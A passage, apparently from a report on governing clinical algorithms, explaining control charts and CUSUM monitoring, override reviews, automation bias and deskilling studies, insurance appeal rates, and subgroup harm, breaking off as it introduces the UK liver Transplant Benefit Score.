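The reverse case, in which performance falls but the inputs and scores show no change, is more dangerous. A fixed algorithm calculates its score from the inputs alone, so if the mix of inputs stays the same, the spread of scores and the alert rate do too. If a virus became the cause of illness in 100 of the 350 patients whom the example alert used to flag correctly, and their records looked just as they did before, the alert would still flag 1,000 patients. Those 100 flags would now be wrong, however, and the PPV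 would fall from 35% to 25%.

In MedLog's New York trial, an algorithm that predicted whether patients would attend appointments did worse during severe weather, when past attendance is probably a poorer guide. Finlayson and colleagues cite a study in which a heart-risk algorithm's scores matched the rate of disease less closely as more people took statins. They also describe a melanoma detector whose specificity differed by up to 40% depending on whether a doctor had marked the skin with a surgical pen. The pen marks are visible in the photographs, but a hospital that tracked only its patients' age, sex and diagnoses would have missed them.

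Dolin and colleagues propose separate tests for a change in the data and for a loss of performance. The performance test checks whether accuracy has fallen by more than a tolerance the hospital has chosen on clinical grounds. Both that test and their test for concept drift need confirmed outcomes, so the hospital has to keep counting how many flagged patients turned out to have sepsis, even if none of the early signs changes for a quarter.

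## Telling a real change from chance

Suppose the example alert's PPV was 35% last quarter and is 31% now, with 1,000 patients flagged each time. That is 310 correct alerts instead of 350, and the committee has to decide whether anyone should act. The count would vary a little even if the algorithm and the patient population stayed the same, just as 1,000 tosses of a coin rarely give exactly 500 heads.

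Many hospital boards look at figures like these without allowing for chance. *Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data* (Neuburger, Walker and colleagues, 2017) cites a review of 1,488 charts used by the boards of 30 English hospitals. Only 6% of the charts had limits showing how much variation to expect by chance.

### False alarms and missed deterioration

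The committee can make two mistakes. The first is a false alarm, in which it acts on a drop that was only chance. Staff may spend 33 hours reading the notes of 200 patients and find nothing. If the committee also suspends an alert that prevents 140 cases of sepsis a quarter, about 47 more cases would occur in a month.

A missed deterioration is a real drop in performance that the committee attributes to chance. If the PPV falls from 35% to 30% while the numbers of flagged patients and sepsis cases stay the same, the alert finds 300 patients with sepsis a quarter instead of 350. The alert misses about 17 more cases for each month that the committee takes to recognize the drop.

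Wider limits make false alarms rarer but real changes harder to detect. *KAISEN* (2026), on auditing clinical risk models, includes 48 test runs on models for 16 diseases. In each run, the data shifted partway through. The narrowest limits detected the shift in 41 runs and raised 59 false alarms. Limits twice as wide detected it in 38 runs and raised 11 false alarms. That seems a good trade-off, although the median delay in detection rose from zero to two batches of data.

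### A control chart for the example alert

A control chart plots a measure over time between two limits that chance alone would rarely cross. The limits usually lie three standard errors either side of the baseline. The standard error measures how far a percentage typically strays by chance:

Standard error = √[PPV × (1 − PPV) ÷ number of alerts]

With a baseline of 35% and about 333 alerts a month, the standard error is 2.6 percentage points, so the monthly limits are about 27% and 43%. With 1,000 alerts a quarter, the standard error falls to 1.5 points and the limits narrow to about 30.5% and 39.5%.

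This quarter's 31% is just inside the limits. If the true PPV were still 35%, a result of 31% or lower would occur in about 0.4% of quarters. Neuburger and colleagues describe two extra rules for such cases. Two out of three consecutive points more than two standard errors from the baseline on the same side count as a change, and so do eight consecutive points on the same side of the baseline. The lower two-standard-error line here is 32%, so a second result below it in either of the next two quarters would count as a change.

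The committee therefore has no reason to suspend the alert, but it should follow up on the drop. The owner can check the software version, the laboratory data and the mix of patients now, and report next month's PPV without waiting for the quarter to end. The case for a real change is weaker if the 35% also comes from a single quarter, because chance affects both figures. Two quarters with the same true PPV would differ by four points or more about 6% of the time.

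How quickly the chart reveals a real change depends on the size of the change and on whether results are plotted monthly or quarterly. Suppose the true PPV drops to 30% and stays there. Each monthly result then has about a 13% chance of falling below the monthly limit, so the average wait is 1 ÷ 0.13, or about eight months. Each quarterly result has about a 63% chance of falling below the quarterly limit, so the average wait is 1.6 quarters, or about five months. The quarterly chart is faster in this case because each result includes more alerts, which makes the limits narrower. If the PPV fell to 20%, the monthly chart would almost certainly show it in the first month, while the quarterly chart would take three months.

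These figures assume that the baseline is exactly right, that the drop is sudden and comes at the start of a reporting period, and that diagnoses are available immediately. They also assume that the alerts' results are independent. A flu outbreak violates that last assumption by producing many similar false alerts at once, so real results vary more than the formula predicts and false alarms about a drop are more common.

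The limits the committee set on clinical grounds still apply alongside the control limits. At the example hospital, a quarterly PPV of 29% is below the committee's 30% limit, and a PPV that low would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 quarters if the true PPV were 35%. At a hospital with a tenth of the admissions and 100 alerts a quarter, it would occur by chance in about one quarter in eight. With 100,000 alerts, by contrast, a fall from 35% to 34.5% would cross the control limit but would hardly matter to patients.

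The same calculation works for the alert rate. With about 770 admissions a week and a baseline of 10%, the limits three standard errors from the baseline are about 6.8% and 13.2%. A hospital that investigated every week outside these limits could expect a false alarm about once every seven years. If it rounded the limits to 7% and 13%, it could expect one every three or four years.

### Adding up small changes

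A control chart judges each point mostly on its own, so it can miss a run of slightly poor months. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds the shortfalls together. To build one for the example alert, the analyst first picks a value halfway between the baseline of 35% and the PPV the committee wants to detect quickly, 30%. That gives 32.5%. Each month, the running total changes as follows:

New total = the larger of 0 and (old total + 32.5 − this month's PPV)

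The total rises after a month below 32.5% and falls after a month above it. It can't go below zero, so a long run of good months doesn't hide a later decline. When the total passes a fixed limit, here seven points, the chart gives a signal and someone investigates. In this invented example, the true PPV drops to about 30% in the third month.

| Month | PPV | 32.5 − PPV | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
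| 1 | 36% | −3.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 34% | −1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 30% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 29% | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 33% | −0.5 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 30% | 2.5 | 8.0 (signal) |

No month came near the control chart's lower limit of 27%. Quarterly results would be 33.3% and 30.7%, both inside the quarterly limits. The CUSUM gives a signal because it combines the evidence from months 3 to 6.

The next table compares the charts, using a standard approximation for the two CUSUMs. A false alarm is a signal that the PPV has fallen when it has not changed.

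| Chart | Average wait to detect a fall to 30% | Extra missed cases in that time | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly control chart | 8 months | 130 | 60 years |
| Quarterly control chart | 5 months | 80 | 190 years |
| Monthly CUSUM, limit of 7 | 3.5 months | 60 | 65 years |
| Monthly CUSUM, limit of 4 | 2.3 months | 40 | 7 years |

A chart that gives one false alarm in 65 years is stricter than a hospital needs. If the hospital accepted one roughly every seven years, about 20 fewer patients would have a missed case each time the PPV really fell this far.

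CUSUM charts detect small shifts faster than the three-error control chart, but they can be slower to detect large ones. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, compares the control chart with a common CUSUM design. If a measure shifts by one standard deviation, the CUSUM takes about 10 points on average to detect it and the control chart takes 44. For a shift of three standard deviations, the CUSUM takes 2.6 points and the control chart 2.0. According to the chapter, people often run both charts together.

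Analysts can also update a CUSUM after every patient. In the version for deaths in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, each outcome gets a weight based on the expected death rate (e) and the higher rate the chart should detect (d):

- a death adds ln(d/e)
- a survival adds ln[(1 − d)/(1 − e)], which is slightly negative

Neuburger and colleagues give an example from a hospital where 3% of patients had died within 90 days of bowel cancer surgery. Its CUSUM was designed to detect a rise to 5%. By these formulas, each death adds 0.51 and each survival subtracts 0.02, so it takes about 25 survivals to cancel one death. The CUSUM signalled in the ninth month of monitoring. The monthly control chart signalled in the thirteenth, and only because of the rule about eight points in a row.

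### Deaths after liver transplants

NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in the UK, has used CUSUM charts for liver transplants every month since January 2002. The charts monitor transplant centres, not an algorithm. They count deaths within 90 days of a transplant, so they can't show whether the allocation score harmed someone who never received a liver. But few health bodies have published so much about how they run such a chart and how they respond to its signals.

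Under NHS Blood and Transplant's *Standard Operating Procedure for Transplanting Centre Following a Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Signal* (2025), statisticians set the expected death rate by averaging deaths over a baseline period, typically the last three years, with more weight given to recent transplants. Some charts use the centre's own rate, and others use the national rate. The statisticians use simulation to choose the limit that triggers a signal, so that the chart detects a significant rise quickly with few false alarms.

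The expected rate is not adjusted for how ill the patients were. A signal can therefore mean that the centre has operated on sicker patients, that its care has worsened, that it has had a run of poor outcomes by chance, or that nothing has changed. According to the procedure, one signal does not usually indicate a systemic problem.

After a signal, the chair of the advisory group for that organ writes to the centre's clinical lead. The centre has four to six weeks to explain every death since the running total last stood at its baseline and to report what staff have changed. If the reviewers see no cause for concern, they record that and close the case. Repeated signals, an unclear explanation or signs of a wider problem can lead to a site visit, with a follow-up report after six months. If the problems persist, the NHS England representative may ask the centre to close temporarily.

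A committee overseeing an algorithm could copy much of this, especially the case-by-case explanation. For the example alert, the owner might review every false alert since the CUSUM was last at zero, or a random sample if there are hundreds.

The charts become stricter after a signal. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary of CUSUM Monitoring of Outcomes Following Liver Transplantation* (2016) explains that a transplant centre's problems rarely have a single cause and that changes take time to work. So since 2008, the running total has restarted partway to the limit after a signal instead of at zero. In the textbook's design, starting halfway to the limit cuts the average wait to detect a shift of one standard deviation from about 10 points to six, while the average time between false alarms falls only from 465 points to 430. A committee could also restart the total partway to the limit after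 it turns a repaired algorithm back on.

Signals are rare. The 2016 summary lists four between 2007 and 2016, three of which required an investigation. Later summaries with the same title report one signal in 49 charts from October 2022 to April 2023 (Jacobs and Taylor, 2023) and one in 48 from May to October 2025 (Wallis and Taylor, 2025). The investigation of the 2022–23 signal was still open four months later. The 2025 signal, for planned adult transplants at Cambridge, did not require a formal response. The body of the 2025 summary mentions "three signals", but its table and conclusion give only one.

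So few signals could mean that care was steady or that the charts missed some declines, and the summaries don't show which. According to the summaries, a centre whose death rate stays the same while other centres improve will never cross a limit based on its own past, so NHS Blood and Transplant also compares centres every year. The baseline also needs updating. In 2016 the charts still used death rates from 2008 to 2011. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025) reports an update in March 2025.

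### Many indicators and repeated looks

A hospital with 50 algorithms and six measures for each has 300 points to check every month. About 0.27% of points fall outside limits of three standard errors by chance alone, so the hospital can expect roughly ten false alarms a year. If it used the looser 5% standard common in research, it could expect about 15 a month.

A committee can widen every chart's limits until all 300 charts together are as unlikely to give a false alarm as one chart was before. The limits would have to move out to about 4.4 standard errors, and the example alert's monthly lower limit would drop from 27% to about 23%. The chart would then take an average of about 20 years to detect a fall in the PPV to 30%. Dolin and colleagues point to less drastic methods that limit the proportion of alarms that are false, instead of trying to prevent every false alarm. A committee can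 also choose one or two measures per algorithm, such as PPV and sensitivity, that require a formal investigation when they cross a limit. It can then do a quick check when any other measure crosses its limit.

Dividing patients into small groups creates more charts with fewer patients in each, which leads to more false alarms and more missed changes.

Testing the same data repeatedly causes a similar problem. An analyst might test the quarter's growing results every week and stop as soon as one test is significant at the 5% level. With ten evenly spaced tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. *WATCH* (2025) presents one of a newer family of methods that let people check the data and stop at any time without exceeding the stated limit on false alarms.

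*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests whether an algorithm's average error since monitoring began has risen by more than a set tolerance. This average responds slowly to late changes because it includes all the earlier results. If the example alert's PPV stayed at 35% for a year and then fell to 30%, its average since launch would take another 18 months to reach 32%. A CUSUM avoids this problem because its total can't fall below zero, so a long run of good months can't offset later bad ones.

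### Rare events and late outcomes

Monthly percentages are of little use for rare events. If an alert contributes to serious harm once in every 500 alerts, most months will have no such events or one. Benneyan (2008), in *Design use and performance of control charts for improvement*, suggests plotting the number of cases or the time between events instead. A single short gap is weak evidence of a change, since about 10% of gaps would be 50 alerts or shorter by chance. In the comparison by Neuburger and colleagues, charts of the gaps between events could confirm that a rare event had become rarer but could not detect an increase. When an event rose from 1% of patients to 3%, the CUSUM needed an average of 320 patients to detect the increase, and the ordinary control chart needed 600.

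Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, tested a CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart on records from a maternity unit in Bristol. They counted babies in poor condition five minutes after birth, about 0.6% of those born to first-time mothers. With the signal limit they chose, the chart would take an average of 710 births to detect a 50% rise in the odds and would give a false alarm every 1,730 births on average. A limit 50% higher would have raised these averages to 1,300 and 4,420. The chart gave two signals among nearly 2,000 first-time mothers in 2005. About one would be expected at that false-alarm rate even if nothing had changed, so the two signals are only modest evidence of a problem. Sibanda and Sibanda advise checking the data's accuracy first after any signal.

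When outcomes arrive late, even a fast chart detects only old problems. The liver signal in October 2025 concerned transplants up to 31 May. A sepsis diagnosis usually takes weeks to settle, but that delay still adds to every waiting time in the table above. The 2016 summary describes a plan to use patients' actual survival times instead of a yes-or-no result at 90 days, which would let the chart include patients whose follow-up is incomplete.

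### Testing with few confirmed diagnoses

Every method so far requires knowing which alerts were correct, and for many algorithms somebody has to read patients' notes to find out. Dolin and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that hospitals should treat monitoring as formal hypothesis testing, with stated error rates, and should get more information from each confirmed diagnosis. Besides the test for a drop larger than a set tolerance, they propose one for a drop below a fixed minimum. If the example alert's baseline of 35% is exact and the tolerance is five points, both tests check whether the PPV is now below 30%.

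The tests assume that the PPV is not below 30% and raise an alarm only if the results would be unlikely on that assumption. With 1,000 confirmed diagnoses and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the measured PPV must be 27.5% or lower to raise an alarm. The committee could instead require evidence that the PPV is still above 30%, in which case the measured figure would have to be at least 32.5%. This quarter's 31% meets neither threshold, so 1,000 diagnoses are too few to establish whether the PPV is above or below 30%.

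The tolerance test, as Dolin and colleagues write it, can't show that performance has held up, although they recommend it for that purpose. When staff have checked few patients, failing to find a drop is weak evidence that there wasn't one. If staff read only 200 sets of notes, the test raises an alarm only when the measured PPV is 24% or lower, so it would miss a true PPV of 25% more often than not. A hospital that wants to show that performance has held up needs the reversed test.

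The paper suggests two ways to get more from a small number of notes. Staff can first read the notes of patients for whom several models give different predictions, since the algorithm is more likely to be wrong about them. The analyst must allow for this selection, or the PPV will look worse than it is. Staff can also use a substitute that is easier to obtain, such as a billing code instead of a doctor's review, or readmission within 30 days instead of 90. Substitutes add errors of their own and can become less reliable over time.

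*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes a method that doesn't use confirmed diagnoses and is intended to detect harmful changes in the data while ignoring harmless ones. The method's guarantees hold only under certain assumptions, and its detection rate varied noticeably between repeated runs.

Dolin and colleagues make their argument in a position paper, without a hospital trial. Their tests assume that patients within each period are independent, which an outbreak or a patient who returns several times would violate. The paper also leaves open how to find the patients most affected by a decline and how to detect a gradual one, and it does not cover algorithms that write text.

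## Warnings from clinicians and patients

People who work with an algorithm can notice a fault before anyone has confirmed a diagnosis. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a breast-screening site where the clinical team saw an AI tool recommending recall for nearly half of all mammograms, three times as many as before. A routine upgrade to the mammography system had altered the images, though the tool itself had not changed. A new threshold brought the recall rate back to normal.

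A chart of the recall rate would also have shown that fault, but staff notice some faults that no chart covers. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists hospital alerts with design faults. One reminded staff to check the medicines a patient took before admission, but it also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record. Another, about suicide risk, relied on diagnoses in the patient's long-term problem list instead of the reason for admission. Staff interrupted by such an alert know at once that it is pointless.

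A committee can't track these observations until someone counts them.

| Observation | Number for the report | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Override | Share of outputs rejected, by ward, job and reason | Staff pick the quickest reason on the list |
| Time before accepting | Median time; share accepted within five seconds | Experienced staff read faster |
| Free-text comment | Comments per 1,000 outputs, by theme | A few people may write most of them |
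| Incident or near miss | Reports per 1,000 outputs, by severity | The count rises when staff get better at reporting |
| Complaint | Complaints about decisions the algorithm influenced | Patients may not know an algorithm was involved |
| Appeal | Share of decisions appealed; share of appeals that succeed | Few people appeal |

Someone should read the comments as well as count them. One nurse's remark that the lactate values look far too low could reveal a units error but would barely change the total. *Why do users override alerts?* proposes summarising comments with a language model, which could save time when there are thousands. The owner should still read every comment that mentions harm.

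### What overrides can and can't show

*Why do users override alerts?* reports that clinicians don't accept or act on about 90% of alerts, sometimes for good reasons such as poor timing.

Doctors sometimes override an alert without disagreeing with it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Doctors overrode the alert 742 of the 1,243 times it appeared, or 60%. In 650 of those cases, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient first. A report that gave only the 60% figure would make these doctors look as if they had rejected the advice.

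The recorded reasons can also be worthless. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that staff at two Saudi hospitals recorded no reason for 38% of some 4.2 million overridden alerts. For another 43%, they chose "physician approved override", which doesn't explain the override. They typed their own reason in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC". A short list of reasons that staff would use, such as "already treated", "wrong patient group" and "data wrong", would probably be more informative.

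In the specimen report on the example alert, 31 of the 520 alerts that staff dismissed (6%) were for patients known to have sepsis, compared with 294 of the 580 alerts they accepted (51%). If staff had dismissed alerts at random, about 154 of the dismissed alerts would have been for patients with sepsis. Staff were evidently using their judgement, although part of the gap may be because accepting an alert leads to the tests and antibiotics that count towards a sepsis diagnosis.

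### Reviewing accepted and rejected outputs

A high override rate can mean that the outputs are poor, that there are too many alerts, or that nobody trained the staff. A rate near zero can mean that the outputs are excellent or that staff have stopped checking them. The committee can investigate by having clinicians review a random sample:

1. Define acceptance. For an image reader, it might mean signing off the finding unchanged. For the example alert, examining the patient is only the first step, so reviewers should also look at whether the clinician then started treatment.
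2. Draw 100 accepted and 100 rejected outputs at random, spread across the whole quarter.
3. Give two reviewers the notes up to the moment of the output, without the clinician's response, and ask each whether the output was right. A third reviewer settles disagreements.
4. Reveal the response and the outcome, and ask whether the response was reasonable. Dismissing a correct alert does no harm if the patient is already on antibiotics.
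5. Compare the errors by ward, shift, job and training, and look at how quickly staff responded.

| Override rate | What the reviewers find | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Almost all the rejected outputs were wrong | Poor outputs | Repair the algorithm or change the threshold |
| High | Many rejected outputs were right, especially on shifts with the most alerts | Too many alerts | Remove repeats; send fewer alerts |
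| High | Many rejected outputs were right, mostly among untrained staff | Lack of training | Train them and repeat the review |
| Near zero | Almost all the accepted outputs were right | Good outputs | Keep sampling |
| Near zero | Many accepted outputs were wrong | Staff have stopped checking | Restrict use until staff check again |

Suppose staff at the example hospital dismissed 800 of 1,000 alerts, and reviewers found that 16 of a sample of 100 dismissed alerts were correct. That suggests staff dismissed about 128 correct warnings in the quarter, though chance alone means the true number could easily be anywhere from 80 to 195. These dismissals may also have several causes at once, since a ward with too many alerts may have untrained staff as well.

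At the other extreme, suppose staff override only ten of an image reader's 1,000 findings. If the reviewers find 12 errors among 100 accepted findings, staff are probably letting about 120 errors through. If they find none, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. For the example alert, it would be alarming even without a review if staff almost never declined to treat, because most flagged patients don't have sepsis.

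### Accepting a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when it is wrong. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when an AI system rarely makes mistakes, and that time pressure and heavy workloads make over-reliance more likely. Regulators still recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs. BMJ Future Health (2026) objects that this relies on clinicians to reliably catch a complex system's errors while caring for patients.

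The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
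|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast imaging simulation with only 20 participants, found that more training gave strong protection, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong.

A randomised trial in Pakistan tested whether training in AI prevents automation bias. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received error-free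 advice. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases.

Doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. The flawed-advice group's averages include three cases without planted errors. If the planted errors explain the whole gap, first-choice accuracy in the flawed cases was about 62%. NEJM Clinician reports that roughly 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of the doctors may never have seen the bad advice.

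Neither experiment compared wrong advice with no advice, so part of each gap may come from losing correct help on hard cases rather than from being misled. Other evidence suggests that wrong advice does mislead people. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong advice reduced accuracy significantly below the baseline. The heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues also suggests this.

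*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a later trial of a way to reduce the bias. In it, 72 AI-trained doctors worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped. The three rating models could also make the same mistakes as the model they were checking, and a green light would then make a wrong answer more convincing.

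All these experiments used written cases or simulated advice, with far more errors than a hospital would tolerate. One trial in real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes written by doctors with and without a chatbot's help, and a classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, so the doctors were probably not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But the comparison did not test what doctors would do when the chatbot was wrong.

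### Losing the skill to check

Clinicians can also lose the skill to notice an error or manage without the algorithm. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The study included only colonoscopies done without the software, 795 in the three months before it was introduced and 648 in the three months after.

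The share of examinations that found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, or by 60 per 1,000 examinations (confidence interval 16 to 105). The 19 doctors were highly experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, and the earlier and later patients differed. The later group included more men, who have more adenomas, so that difference would not explain a fall in detection. But Zhou notes that other differences may remain and that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

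*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using the software. The table shows the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before | With the software | Afterwards |
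|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse afterwards than before. The inexperienced doctors had gained more than a year of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Some of them also did few examinations in that phase.

The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the software is gone. The Polish situation is closer to what a hospital would face in an outage, because the software would disappear suddenly while staff were still used to it. A committee could track any loss by comparing unaided performance each year, using days when the software is off or stored cases without its marks.

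### Test cases with known errors

The trials by Qazi and colleagues and by Dratsch and colleagues suggest that a hospital could measure vigilance by giving staff some outputs that are known to be wrong and counting how many they reject. Airports test luggage screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons onto X-ray pictures of bags.

The hospital needs to measure both the share of wrong outputs that staff reject and the share of right outputs that they accept, because someone who rejected everything would catch every planted error but also reject every correct output. Small samples also make the scores uncertain. If a radiologist catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the score is 80%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 58% to 92%. If ten radiologists together catch 160 of 200, the range is about 74% to 85%. The results can therefore describe a department but are too imprecise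 to rank its members.

The most serious objection is that a planted error could hurt someone. A false finding could stay in a real patient's record, or a doctor could leave a sick patient to attend to an invented one. Staff may feel deceived, and they may stop reporting their own mistakes if managers use the results to discipline them. Planted cases also take time away from patients.

Testing staff on stored cases, away from live care, avoids the danger to patients. The Royal College of Radiologists already recommends training in which staff practise overriding wrong results in a simulated or offline setting, and a hospital could score those sessions. However, people who know they are being tested look harder, and if half the cases contain errors, as in the Pakistani trial's flawed group, they may also become more suspicious than on an ordinary shift. A poor score is therefore strong evidence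 of a problem, but a good one is only mildly reassuring. Planting errors in live work seems defensible only when software can reveal and remove each one before it affects a decision, and when staff have agreed in advance.

### Incidents and complaints

Staff may see a problem and say nothing because they expect the algorithm to deal with it. In an illustrative case from the Royal College of Radiologists, a radiographer notices a bleed on a child's brain scan but does not tell the radiologist, assuming the AI tool will move the scan to the top of the list. The tool is not approved for children and does not move it, so the report is several hours late. The department then changes its system to put all children's head scans first. A near-miss report about an earlier child could have led to the same change before anyone came to harm.

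In 2012 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services found that hospitals' incident reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the events, of all kinds, that harmed Medicare patients. Incidents involving algorithms may be even easier to miss, because someone first has to realise that the output was wrong. Most participants in the heart-sound experiment did not notice the system getting worse.

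A committee can use the sample of notes to estimate how many cases go unreported. If reviewers find ten cases in which a wrong output delayed treatment, and staff had reported two of them, the reporting system is catching about a fifth. A rise in reports after staff training may mean that reporting has improved, provided the reviewers are not also finding more harm.

Patients and relatives can notice other problems, such as a drafted note that records a symptom they never mentioned, or a refusal that ignores part of their history. Complaints staff can add a box to the complaint form for "an algorithm may have influenced this decision" and check it against the log, so patients don't need to know which software the hospital uses. Organised groups may object to an algorithm's design as well as to individual decisions, as patient groups did with the UK's liver allocation score.

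### Reversals on appeal

A reversal on appeal is stronger evidence of a wrong decision than a complaint, because someone has reviewed the decision again. Some US health insurers use algorithms to help decide how long to pay for a patient's care after a hospital stay. A lawsuit filed in 2023 alleges that UnitedHealth used one called nH Predict to cut off payments for older patients' care. It also alleges that more than 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed. These are the plaintiffs' claims, not court findings. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions.

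In 2024, the majority staff of a US Senate subcommittee reported that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, as the company automated more of its process. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show how many denials were wrong or whether an algorithm caused them.

A high reversal rate doesn't show how many denials were wrong, because people who appeal may have stronger cases, better records or more help from a doctor than those who don't. Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 denials, patients appeal 100, and the insurer reverses 75. Even if every reversal corrects an error and every upheld denial was right, the overall error rate could be anywhere from 0.75%, if none of the 9,900 unappealed denials were wrong, to 99.75%, if all of them were. Insurers also reverse some denials because the patient has sent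 new documents, so the original decision may have been reasonable on the information available.

The inspector general's reports on Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of Medicare, show how much the share of appealed denials that are overturned can differ from the share of all denials that are wrong. A 2018 report found that insurers overturned 75% of the denials that were appealed between 2014 and 2016, but that patients and providers appealed only about 1% of denials. For a 2022 report, reviewers examined a random sample of denied requests for approval of care, whether or not anyone had appealed, and found that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. The reports cover different years and kinds of denial, and neither isolates decisions made with an algorithm. Even so, 13% is a far better guide than 75% to how often insurers wrongly refuse care. An insurer could estimate its algorithm's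 error rate by reviewing a random sample of its own denials, and could do so sooner if successful appeals rise.

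## Harm to some patient groups: the UK liver allocation score

A random sample of decisions gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate, but that rate can stay steady while the error rate for one group of patients rises sharply. Suppose 25 of the example alert's 500 sepsis patients each quarter are having chemotherapy, and the alert's sensitivity for them falls from 70% to 50%. The alert then misses five more of these patients each quarter, but its overall sensitivity falls only from 70% to 69%, well above the committee's limit of 60%.

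A separate line for chemotherapy patients would show the drop, but one quarter's data would be too little to confirm it. If the alert's true sensitivity for them were still 70%, it would find 13 or fewer of the 25 in about 4% of quarters by chance. A hospital that tracked 20 groups of this size could expect nearly one such result every quarter. Over four quarters, the alert would find about 50 of 100, and the probability of a result that low by chance would be far below 1 in 10,000.

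The next table shows roughly how many sepsis cases an analyst needs to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

| Sensitivity falls to | Sepsis cases needed | Time for a group with 25 cases a quarter | Time for the whole hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35 | 4 months | 1 week |
| 60% | 136 | 16 months | 4 weeks |
| 65% | 534 | Over 5 years | 3 months |

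The committee's own rule, which calls for an investigation when a group's sensitivity is 10 points below that of other patients, would also be unreliable here. With 25 cases a quarter, chance alone would trigger it in about one in seven quarters. Applying the rule to the past four quarters together would lower the false alarm rate to about 2%.

Patients could come to harm during a year's wait, so in the meantime staff can read the notes of all 25 patients, which takes about four hours at ten minutes each. Chemotherapy often lowers the white cell count, and if the algorithm treats a low count as reassuring, a doctor may spot the pattern after reading a few missed cases. The committee should also choose the patient groups before the results are in, as it does with its limits.

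### Accurate predictions of the wrong thing

Counting errors by group doesn't help if the algorithm is predicting the wrong thing. In the best-known example, which Obermeyer and colleagues described in *Science* in 2019, American health systems used an algorithm to choose patients for extra support. The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs as a stand-in for how ill they would be. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients got lower scores. If the scores had reflected illness instead, Black patients would have made up 47% of those the algorithm selected automatically, rather than 18%.

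The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so a quarterly report on the accuracy of those predictions by race would not have shown the problem. The researchers found it by comparing the health of Black and white patients who had the same score.

### How the liver score works

The UK's liver allocation score raises a similar question about what an algorithm should predict. There are too few donor livers for everyone who needs one. Allen, Taylor and colleagues report in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that until 20 March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant offered each liver to a transplant centre based on the donor's location, and the centre chose a patient by estimated need. Since then, it has offered most livers donated after brain death to named patients anywhere in the country. Centres still choose who gets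 a liver donated after circulatory death, when the donor's heart has stopped.

For most adults on the list, a computer works out a Transplant Benefit Score each time a liver becomes available:

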